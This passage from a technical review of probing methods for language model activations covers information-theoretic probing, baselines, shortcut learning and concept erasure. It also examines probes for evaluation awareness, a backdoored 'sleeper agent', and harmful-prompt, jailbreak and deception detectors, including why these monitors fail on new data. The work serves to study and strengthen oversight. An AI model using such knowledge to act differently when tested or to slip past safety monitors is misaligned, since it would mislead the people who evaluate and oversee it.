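Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define what a representation R holds about a property T as their mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about T that comes from knowing R:

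I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between a property T and a representation R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits without R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains when R is known. A probe's average loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct value of T. This loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so using it in place of H(T | R) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. By this definition, it makes no difference whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

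Under this definition, a network's activations can't hold more information about T than the text does, because the network computes them from the text alone. If every text gets different activations, someone could in principle recover the text from them, so they hold exactly as much information as the text. The detector with only two internal numbers doesn't meet this condition, but BERT almost certainly does, because it has hundreds of finely graded numbers for each word. So does nearly any network of that size with random weights. A perfect probe on BERT would therefore measure only how much information the text holds about T, which is a property of language rather than of BERT.

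Pimentel and colleagues also trained the best probes they could find on a multilingual version of BERT and on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. FastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT only matched fastText or did slightly worse. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its vector identifies the word, and the word determines the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data and call for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract a property.

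Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had recently proposed a definition that can serve this purpose. They measure the information available to a limited reader, who may use only predictors from some set V:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when predicting T from R, and H_V(T) is the lowest without R. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages that contain full information about an opponent's plans. A reader with realistic computing power can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the messages, so computation can create *usable* information.

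The same thing can happen inside a classifier. Suppose two internal numbers, each 0 or 1, record whether a message contains "refund" and whether it contains "thanks", and all four combinations are equally common. The property to predict is whether exactly one of the words is present. The best logistic regression gives every message a probability of 0.5, so a linear reader gets 0 bits of information. A small MLP can classify every message correctly, which gives it 1 bit. If the next layer computes the property and stores it as a third number, the linear reader gets 1 bit too. Mutual information is 1 bit both before and after that layer, so measuring it would not show that the layer made the property linearly readable.

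Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They argue that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information, and that the choice of probe is a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a property. That seems right, but it means that every result depends on the probe. An audit needs to establish what the rest of the network uses, and the network may use properties that a linear probe misses and ignore others that the probe finds.

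### What a layer adds to the words

Researchers often subtract the score of a simple baseline, such as a probe on the input word vectors, from the score of a probe on a later layer. This can hide what the layer contributes. Suppose a word alone determines its part of speech in 90% of cases, and a guess is right in half of the others, so the baseline scores 95%. A layer that records only the parts of speech of the ambiguous words would score far lower, so the subtraction would give a large negative number even though the layer contains the information the baseline lacks.

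Hewitt and colleagues' method, conditional probing, gives the probe both sources at once:

contribution = score(baseline and layer together) − score(baseline alone)

In the example, the two sources together score 100%, so the layer contributes 5 points.

On real networks, conditional probing changed the results for parts of speech but not for sentiment. For parts of speech, ordinary subtraction showed that ELMo's first contextual layer added 0.20 bits of usable information to the input vectors and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less than it seemed. In RoBERTa, information from context lasted into much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction suggested, and the information that faded was what the input words already provided.

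In current models, the input words remain a strong alternative explanation for a probe's result. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can read properties of a word's letters largely from its input vector, in models of every size tested. Asking the model about a property adds a signal at the position of the answer, and only that signal grows with model size. The paper recommends reporting word-only baselines before treating a probe result at the answer position as hidden knowledge.

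### Properties that the task never needed

All these methods refine the claim that a model encodes a property. The main evidence that encoding does not imply use comes from Ravichander and colleagues, whose experiment on verb tense appeared in the first section. They also made training sets from MNLI in which every sentence had a singular subject, or in which every sentence had a singular object. As with tense, they compared models trained on these sets, which contained between about 43,000 and 102,000 pairs, with models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

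One of the four models added up the word vectors of a sentence, and the other three were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word. All four started from GloVe vectors, which are trained separately on a large body of text. The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units. Its training and test sentences had different key words, so memorising words could not explain its success.

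Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the experiment with word vectors that started as random numbers. The table gives the range of probe accuracy across the four models, where chance is 50%.

| Property | GloVe, property constant | GloVe, property varies | Random start, property constant | Random start, property varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 78–83% | 80–83% | 61–63% | 61–64% |
| Subject number | 76–80% | 77–82% | 67–71% | 67–70% |
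| Object number | 72–75% | 73–76% | 62–64% | 64–65% |

Whether the other two properties varied in the NLI training data also made little difference. Replacing the GloVe vectors made a large difference, though the probes still performed above chance. Much of what the probes found therefore came from the earlier training of the word vectors rather than from NLI. A researcher who probed only the finished NLI model could easily have concluded that the task had taught it about tense.

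The training sets were probably not perfectly uniform. A program sorted the sentences, and its labels agreed with those of the standard probing dataset only 88 to 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The premise and hypothesis are strings of up to 30 letters, and the premise "entails" the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* after the first letter of some strings and later trained a probe to detect it. They tried four arrangements:

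- *c* appears in a random half of the strings
- *c* appears in premises that begin with *a*, which does not reveal the answer
- *c* appears in every string that begins with *a*, so it can replace part of the rule
- *c* appears in both strings whenever the answer is entailment, so it gives the answer away

The probe detected *c* well above chance in all four cases, including the first, where the letter was pure noise. This is stronger evidence than the result for tense. The correct answer depends only on the first letters, so the more accurate a model is on strings with and without *c*, the less *c* can be affecting its answers.

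Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the representation from 10 to 600 numbers. Accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, but the probe did worse on the smaller representations. A likely reason is that training rewards a model for keeping the first letter but doesn't penalise it for also keeping *c*, so *c* disappears only when the representation has little room. A larger probe did not necessarily detect *c* better.

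They did not test transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and current language models. Transformers have plenty of room for unneeded information. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer.

### Probes as a source of hypotheses

Belinkov's review concludes that probing supports relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than another, but that showing a network uses the property requires changing the representation and observing the effect. Some early researchers thought that a linear probe reveals the features a network uses, but by 2026 Belinkov's conclusion was the standard advice. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses to test by changing the representation. They also recommend control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, results for all layers, and repeated runs with different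 random seeds and data splits.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes reversing the probe, so that it predicts the activations from known properties of the text. The reversed probe measures how much of the activations those properties explain. A linear probe can detect capital letters perfectly from one of 768 activations, even if knowing about the capitals would predict almost nothing about the other 767.

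A probe may be enough for detection even without evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a language model trained to misbehave when the prompt gives the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Projecting new activations onto that direction distinguished prompts that trigger misbehaviour from those that don't, with an AUC above 0.99. They suggest this worked because the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would separate the two kinds of prompt. The high score therefore doesn't establish that the direction represents danger.

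## What can a probe pick up besides the property it is trained on?

A probe can use anything in the activations that separates the groups of texts in its training data. If all the polite messages came from one company's inbox and all the impolite ones from another's, a politeness probe could score well by detecting which inbox a message came from. Control tasks with random labels don't expose this problem, because random labels have no connection with the inbox.

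### Recognising a test or recognising multiple choice

Several research groups have used probes to study evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from messages that people sent to chatbots. The two kinds of text differ in format as well as purpose, because benchmark questions tend to follow a rigid template.

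Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format with a 2×2 design:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (a set of maths word problems) | ShareGPT messages that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or word problems |
| **Free text** | first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

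The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 8B. A standard probe was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and unaltered ShareGPT messages, and a paired probe was trained on all four cells. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Reformatted ShareGPT messages |
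|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

When a prompt's format and purpose pointed to different labels, the standard probe's label matched the format. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova selected ShareGPT messages with the same length distribution as the benchmark questions. Formality can't explain it either, because the standard probe labelled almost none of the messages as evaluation after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but kept their structure.

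The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because each combination of context and format comes from its own source. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the context, but a probe that recognised MuTual, the three benchmarks, ShareGPT and DeepSeek-V3's rewrites would get the same scores, since the test prompts were a random fifth of the same pooled data. The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because the first line of an everyday conversation gives hardly any sign that it comes from a test. The probe could also have used length, since the evaluation prompts are shorter in both formats. The MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the reformatted messages.

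Devbunova also ran the probes on 920 prompts from two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, and both probes labelled every prompt as ordinary use. Researchers wrote these prompts to test models, so if a MuTual line counts as an evaluation prompt, these do too, and the paired probe got all 920 wrong. This is the closest the study comes to a test on new sources.

To rule out source recognition, each combination of class and format needs at least two sources, and the test set must come only from sources not used in training. For example, the probe could be trained on MMLU, MuTual and ShareGPT, then tested on GSM8K, a second dialogue dataset and a second collection of chatbot messages. A different language model would reformat the test data. If the probe still separated evaluation from ordinary use in both formats, recognising particular datasets could not explain the result.

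Language models also seem to rely on format when asked directly whether a prompt is an evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts, where chance is 0.5. The best model reached only 0.622 on those prompts. Part of the drop may come from the data, since a model that sees only the first line of a MuTual dialogue has little evidence that it is a test.

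### Probes for harmful prompts

A probe that flags harmful requests takes little extra compute, because the language model computes the activations anyway. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained such probes on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two sets, but far lower on prompts from other datasets. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the instruction dataset Alpaca as the harmless training data.

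| Harmful training data | Accuracy, same datasets | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |

The last three columns should be read together because HarmBench contains only harmful prompts. A probe that labeled every prompt harmless would score 0% there and 100% on Dolly. At this threshold, the second probe flagged HarmBench prompts barely more often than Dolly prompts, so it hardly separated the two.

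Wang and colleagues argue that the probes learned surface patterns instead of harmfulness. Their first evidence is a surface baseline, a naive Bayes classifier that counts words and short word sequences. It scored between 84 and 100% within datasets, usually above 95%. Word counts are therefore enough to separate the classes in these datasets, and a near-perfect probe score is no evidence that the probe detects harm. But equal scores do not show that the two classifiers use the same cues. One could rely on "how to" and the other on the subject of the request, and only texts where these cues point to different labels can tell the classifiers apart.

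The paper's second experiment used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For the Llama probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original AdvBench prompts to 20.6% on the rewrites. The correct label for the rewrites is "harmless", so the probe still flagged 79.4% of them as harmful. The paper calls results like this "near-complete failure when harmful semantic content is removed", which could be misread as meaning that the probe stopped flagging the prompts. Across three models and four datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites.

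These false alarms are good evidence that the probes respond to something the rewrites share with the originals. That could include more than sentence structure, because most of the words stayed the same and GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the words they replace.

To test the role of structure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites. The Llama probe's accuracy on the AdvBench rewrites rose to 96.0%, meaning it now labelled nearly all of them harmless. Wang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the loss of "instructional patterns", but a paraphrase also changes vocabulary, length and tone. A useful control would be a placebo edit, in which GPT-4o rewords the same texts but keeps their instructional form. If the probe still flagged them, the form would be the likelier cause.

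The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Some prompt guards react to trigger words in a similar way.

The language models may still encode harmfulness. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly. This test used the original prompts, not the rewrites that the probes got wrong. Still, the result suggests that the probes failed largely because of their training data, which a probe could classify correctly without detecting harmfulness.

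### Leaving out a whole dataset

Combining many datasets doesn't solve the problem if the test set comes from the same mixture. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied probes for malicious prompts, including prompt injections, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and plainly harmful requests. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets, two of which were so similar that the main results count them as one, leaving 17.

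In ordinary cross-validation, each test set is a random fifth of all the prompts, so every dataset appears in both training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing changes the split:

1. Set aside one dataset completely.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Score the prompts in the dataset left out.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the one left out.

For a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. On three other models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each with and without its own training data in the mixture. (The two columns use different samples of each dataset.)

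| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, six entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so knowing which of these datasets a prompt came from is enough to label it. A logistic regression on sparse autoencoder features identified the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts, and one on the raw activations did so for 89.1%, compared with about 6% by chance. The malicious-prompt probe could therefore use dataset identity as a shortcut, but these results don't show that it does.

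### Coefficient retention

Fomin looked for shortcuts in the probe's weights. If a feature is a sign of malicious prompts in general, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from training. With w for the weight of feature j in the full probe and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ for its weight in a probe trained without dataset i,

retention of j = the smallest value of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w over all datasets i

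Suppose a feature for email headers has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 0.3 when one dataset is left out, and at least 1.8 when any other is left out. Its retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 sparse autoencoder features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma 3 27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

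A sound feature can have low retention. For example, only one of the datasets contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools, so a feature that correctly recognised those attacks would lose its weight when that dataset was left out. Two features that usually occur together can also exchange weight when the data changes, with little effect on the predictions. High retention doesn't prove that a feature is sound either, because a shortcut that several datasets share would keep its weight whichever one was left out.

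### Shortcuts or new kinds of example?

A probe can do badly on a new dataset because it relied on shortcuts, or because the dataset contains something that was missing from its training data. The 8.4-point gap on Llama probably reflects both, but the results don't show how much each contributes.

Results on Enron, a collection of ordinary business emails, show how hard it is to separate a learned shortcut from a lack of harmless emails in training. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it was trained on others from the collection, and 17.4% when the whole collection was left out. The remaining emails in the training mixture come from two datasets of attacks, one entirely malicious and the other 95% malicious, so the probe could easily have learned the shortcut that emails are suspicious. But it had also seen almost no harmless emails. Adding harmless emails from another source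 would be the remedy in either case.

Removing the 14 shortcut features changed the average AUC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Shortcuts could still cause it, because other features can carry the same information, as "money back" can when "refund" is removed.

A stricter test, which leaves out a whole category of attack, gives better evidence of how the probe handles new kinds of example. When AdvBench and HarmBench were left out of training one at a time, the probe detected 71.1% of their harmful requests on average. When both were left out, it detected 44.6%, so examples from one had helped it with the other. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, leaving out the whole category rather than one dataset at a time lowered accuracy by one point or less. Related datasets had helped little in those categories, which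 suggests that the differences between individual datasets matter more than the type of attack.

Part of the gap may come from how the AUC is calculated. A different probe scores each dataset, and the pooled AUC compares scores across all the datasets. If one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, the pooled AUC falls even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. But the probes also differed in how well they ranked prompts within a dataset. Among the six datasets that contain both classes, AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

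### Matching length and format

The most direct control is to build training pairs that differ only in the property. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe direction built from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a user's request and the other as a test. According to the paper, the pairs match in style, length and topic, and the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching rules out the format problem in Devbunova's data. But the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark or a test, so the probe may detect mentions of testing rather than a model's recognition of a test that isn't labelled as one.

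Where researchers read the activations can matter as much as how they match the texts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes probes for detecting when a model is about to write that it may be in a test. The positive examples are the first sentences that say this, and the negatives are sentences of similar length and format from reasoning that never mentions it. The probe reads the token just before each sentence, so it can't rely on the words of that sentence.

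If certain words give the label away, a dataset can include the same words in examples of both labels. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports on probes for whether a sentence describes something morally good or bad. In one dataset, both sentences in each pair contain the same morally loaded verb, so only the context decides the label. A probe still scored 0.85 on sentence constructions left out of its training, which it could not have done by recognising the verb. The authors argue that this makes another common check, leaving out individual words, unnecessary, but they leave testing on paraphrases to future work.

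Matching only works for differences that someone has thought of. Deception probes are usually trained on honest and deceptive answers, and the deceptive answers usually contain false statements. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, describes a test of earlier deception probes on texts that contain falsehoods but no intent to deceive. Some were sarcastic, some came from a game of giving only wrong answers, and others had the model play a medieval peasant or translate someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. The paper attributes the errors to surface cues and framing, but falsehood is not a surface cue. The probes may have been good at detecting false statements, which would still make them poor detectors of intent.

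*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight such probes, all linear, and describes training data as the biggest difference between them. One was trained on simple affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish translations. Negation is a useful control because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same pair of names, but only the first is true. A probe that only recognised names that belong together would therefore fail on the negated statements.

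### Regressing out surface features

If the texts can't be matched, researchers sometimes try to subtract the effect of surface features from the activations. They fit a linear formula that predicts each activation vector h from features such as length, subtract the prediction, and train the probe on the remainder:

remainder = h − (prediction of h from the surface features)

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Qwen3-14B encodes three modes of reasoning: deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). The 250 questions for each mode came from a separate benchmark. A linear probe identified the mode with 100% accuracy. After the researchers regressed out the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They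 concluded that the separation between modes came entirely from format.

The regression would have produced this result whatever the activations encoded. Each benchmark represents exactly one mode, so removing the effect of the benchmark also removes the effect of the mode. The formula effectively predicts each benchmark's average activation vector, and subtracting it leaves three groups with nearly the same average. When the group averages are equal, the best logistic regression ignores the activations and gives every class the same probability. If the three benchmarks had been in English, French and German, the same calculation would have wrongly suggested that the model does not encode the language of the text.

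Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. The original 100% isn't evidence of reasoning modes either, because the probe could reach it just by recognising the benchmark. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options was not its only clue. With one benchmark per mode, no statistical adjustment can separate the two explanations. Separating them would take benchmarks that each contain several modes, or several benchmarks for each mode, with some kept back for testing.

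Regression is more useful when the surface feature and the label are only partly correlated. If polite messages are longer on average but many short ones are polite too, regressing out length leaves much of the politeness signal in place. It still removes the part of that signal that varies with length, and a linear regression misses any nonlinear effect of length.

### A strong surface baseline

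Another approach is to measure how well a classifier can do without the model's activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is typical of careful current practice, reports one control that replaces the model's hidden states with counts of three- to five-character sequences and another that uses shuffled labels.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sets a higher standard. His subject is contamination, which means that a model has seen the questions of a benchmark in training. A contamination probe tries to separate questions the model may have seen from comparable ones it has not. Braun's surface baseline combines four kinds of information:

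- the average of the token vectors that enter the first layer
- counts of character sequences
- simple measures such as length, punctuation and the share of digits
- how predictable the text is to a different language model that has not seen the questions

The last item matters because some texts are easier to predict for any model, and a probe could mistake that for familiarity.

Braun shows that the obvious next step, subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's, can go badly wrong. He simulated activations with no contamination and tested whether the largest difference at any layer was significant. The test should have given a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

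| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

Adding thousands of character sequences to strengthen a baseline may weaken it when there are only a few hundred training texts, because the classifier has more weights to estimate and estimates them less well. The larger baseline therefore scored lower, which made the probe's unchanged accuracy look like evidence of contamination.

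Braun avoids the subtraction by comparing layers with each other. If the weights c for the layers add up to zero, the baseline cancels out:

Σ c × (probe accuracy at the layer − baseline accuracy) = Σ c × probe accuracy at the layer

Giving early layers negative weights and late layers positive ones shows whether the two groups become easier to separate deeper in the network. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read with depth, so Braun estimates that trend from two groups of unseen texts that differ on the surface, and subtracts it. This correction was very noisy on real models. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when he accounted for the correction's uncertainty.

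Even a simple baseline can change how we interpret a probe result. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe to tell test questions from user requests on 400 prompts from SAD, a dataset about models' knowledge of their own situation. The probe kept an AUC of at least 0.98 when a language model rewrote the prompts, although the rewriting lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on them from 57.5% to 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence of a representation that does not depend on format. But Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that word counts alone separate the original prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice", "would" and "say" mark the test questions, and "write", "message" and "me" mark the user requests. If the rewrites kept enough of this vocabulary, that could explain why the probe still worked. Running the word-count classifier on the rewrites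 would show whether they did.

### Varying the prompts

Many studies of evaluation awareness don't train a probe on labelled test data. They take a set of tasks, add an introduction that describes either a test or ordinary use, and subtract one average activation vector from the other:

direction = average(activations with the test introduction) − average(activations with the ordinary introduction)

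The researchers then measure how well this direction separates other prompts, such as the 400 from SAD. The two prompts in each pair contain the same task, so they can't differ in topic or format. They can still differ in the wording of their introductions, which the researchers choose.

Noël measured how much that choice matters by writing six introductions of each kind and building a direction from each of the 36 possible pairs, using the same tasks every time. Two directions built from the same pair of introductions but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Directions built from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37. Adding more tasks therefore makes the estimate more precise but no less dependent on the wording of the introductions.

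The wording of the introductions can reverse a conclusion about how the score changes with model size. Noël correlated the scores of four sizes of Qwen2.5 with the logarithm of model size. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs of introductions and negative for 15. With one fixed description of a monitored trial, the correlation was +0.94 when the contrast was an agent in the middle of a job and −0.82 when the contrast was a private everyday chat. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends were similar on separate halves of the 400 test prompts, so the pattern was not just noise from the prompts. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within the range Noël produced by changing the introductions.

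Noël also checked what score a meaningless direction would get. He took the contrasting prompts from one of those earlier studies, swapped the two labels in a random selection of the pairs, and recomputed the direction. It scored between 70 and 116% of the published values. Those values are the best scores across all layers, so a meaningless direction can score well if it does so by chance at any one layer.

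A similarity of 0.37 is still far more than two unrelated directions would have in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Noël estimates that about 27% of the variation in the directions is common to all the introductions. That common part could be the model's representation of being tested, and averaging over many introductions would reveal it. Noël recommends using at least about nine introductions to compare models, under favourable assumptions. But averaging removes only what is peculiar to individual introductions. If every description of a test were more formal than every description of ordinary use, the average direction would contain formality too.

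## Does erasing a signal from the representation show that the model uses it?

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, an experimenter can remove the property from the activations and check whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed doing this in four steps:

1. Run the model on a text up to a chosen layer.
2. Edit the activations at that layer so that a probe can no longer read the property from them.
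3. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations and record the output.
4. Do the same with a random edit of equal size, and compare the results.

Researchers call step 2 concept erasure. The random edit is needed because almost any change to the activations hurts the model's performance somewhat. If erasing the property hurts performance no more than the random edit does, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

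In the complaint detector with a spare internal number for capital letters, setting that number to 0 would be enough. Real networks rarely represent a property with a single number, so most of the difficulty is in step 2.

### Projecting out a direction

A linear probe's prediction depends on h·w, the sum of the activations h weighted by w. If w has length 1, this sum measures how far h extends in the direction of w. Subtracting that part gives

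h′ = h − (h·w)w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). After this edit h′·w is 0 for every text, so the probe gives the same answer every time. But another direction may still carry the property, and a new probe could find it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step in a loop called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
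2. Project its direction out of all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

If the property has many possible values, each round removes several directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe word vectors. Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate male-biased from female-biased words. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so INLP had removed only the gender information that a linear classifier could use.

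### What BERT needs to predict a word

Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still produced the right word. Accuracy before INLP was 94%, because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, random erasure | Word accuracy, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
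| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet erasing the boundaries did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. BERT may have used them in earlier layers. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 28 points more than random erasure did.

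The table gives little support for Elazar and colleagues' further conclusion that grammatical relations are important. Erasing these relations removed 738 of 768 directions, which leaves almost nothing of the representation, and erasing random directions did nearly as much damage. When the team repeated the experiment with the target word masked, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of erasure.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085, p = 0.87), but six properties are too few to rule out a relationship. Measuring the effect as the damage beyond that of random erasure raises the correlation to 0.58, which is also compatible with chance. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a probe can easily detect a property that makes no difference to the output.

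The errors also suggest that BERT uses part of speech. With the target word masked, erasing part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". Losing information about which part of speech a sentence needs would cause this kind of mistake, whereas there is no particular reason to expect general damage to turn function words into content words.

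### The smallest edit that defeats linear probes

Removing 264 directions to erase 12 categories seems excessive. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that, for gender in word vectors, removing only the direction between the two groups' average vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

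*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation vector. This holds for the usual convex loss functions, including the one used in logistic regression. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's average loss can't be lower than it would be if each vector were replaced by its class average. When the class averages are all equal, the probe would then receive the same vector every time and could only make a constant guess.

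LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no property, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here d is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The edit moves each vector along d by an amount that depends on the vector's position. Replacing h − μ with d makes the fraction equal to 1, so the edit removes exactly the gap between the class averages.

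*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help separate two classes when its average is the same for both. Suppose one class always scores 0, and the other scores −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both average 0, but ranking by the score separates them with an AUC of 0.75.

*LEACE* also repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance. LEACE removed 17 directions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 once they subtracted the effect of random erasure, so INLP's peak at layer 6 probably comes from removing information other than part of speech.

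### Training a new probe after the erasure

Many researchers skip the loop and remove only the direction of their first probe. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains what can go wrong with two internal numbers that both store the same yes-or-no property y:

h = (y, y)

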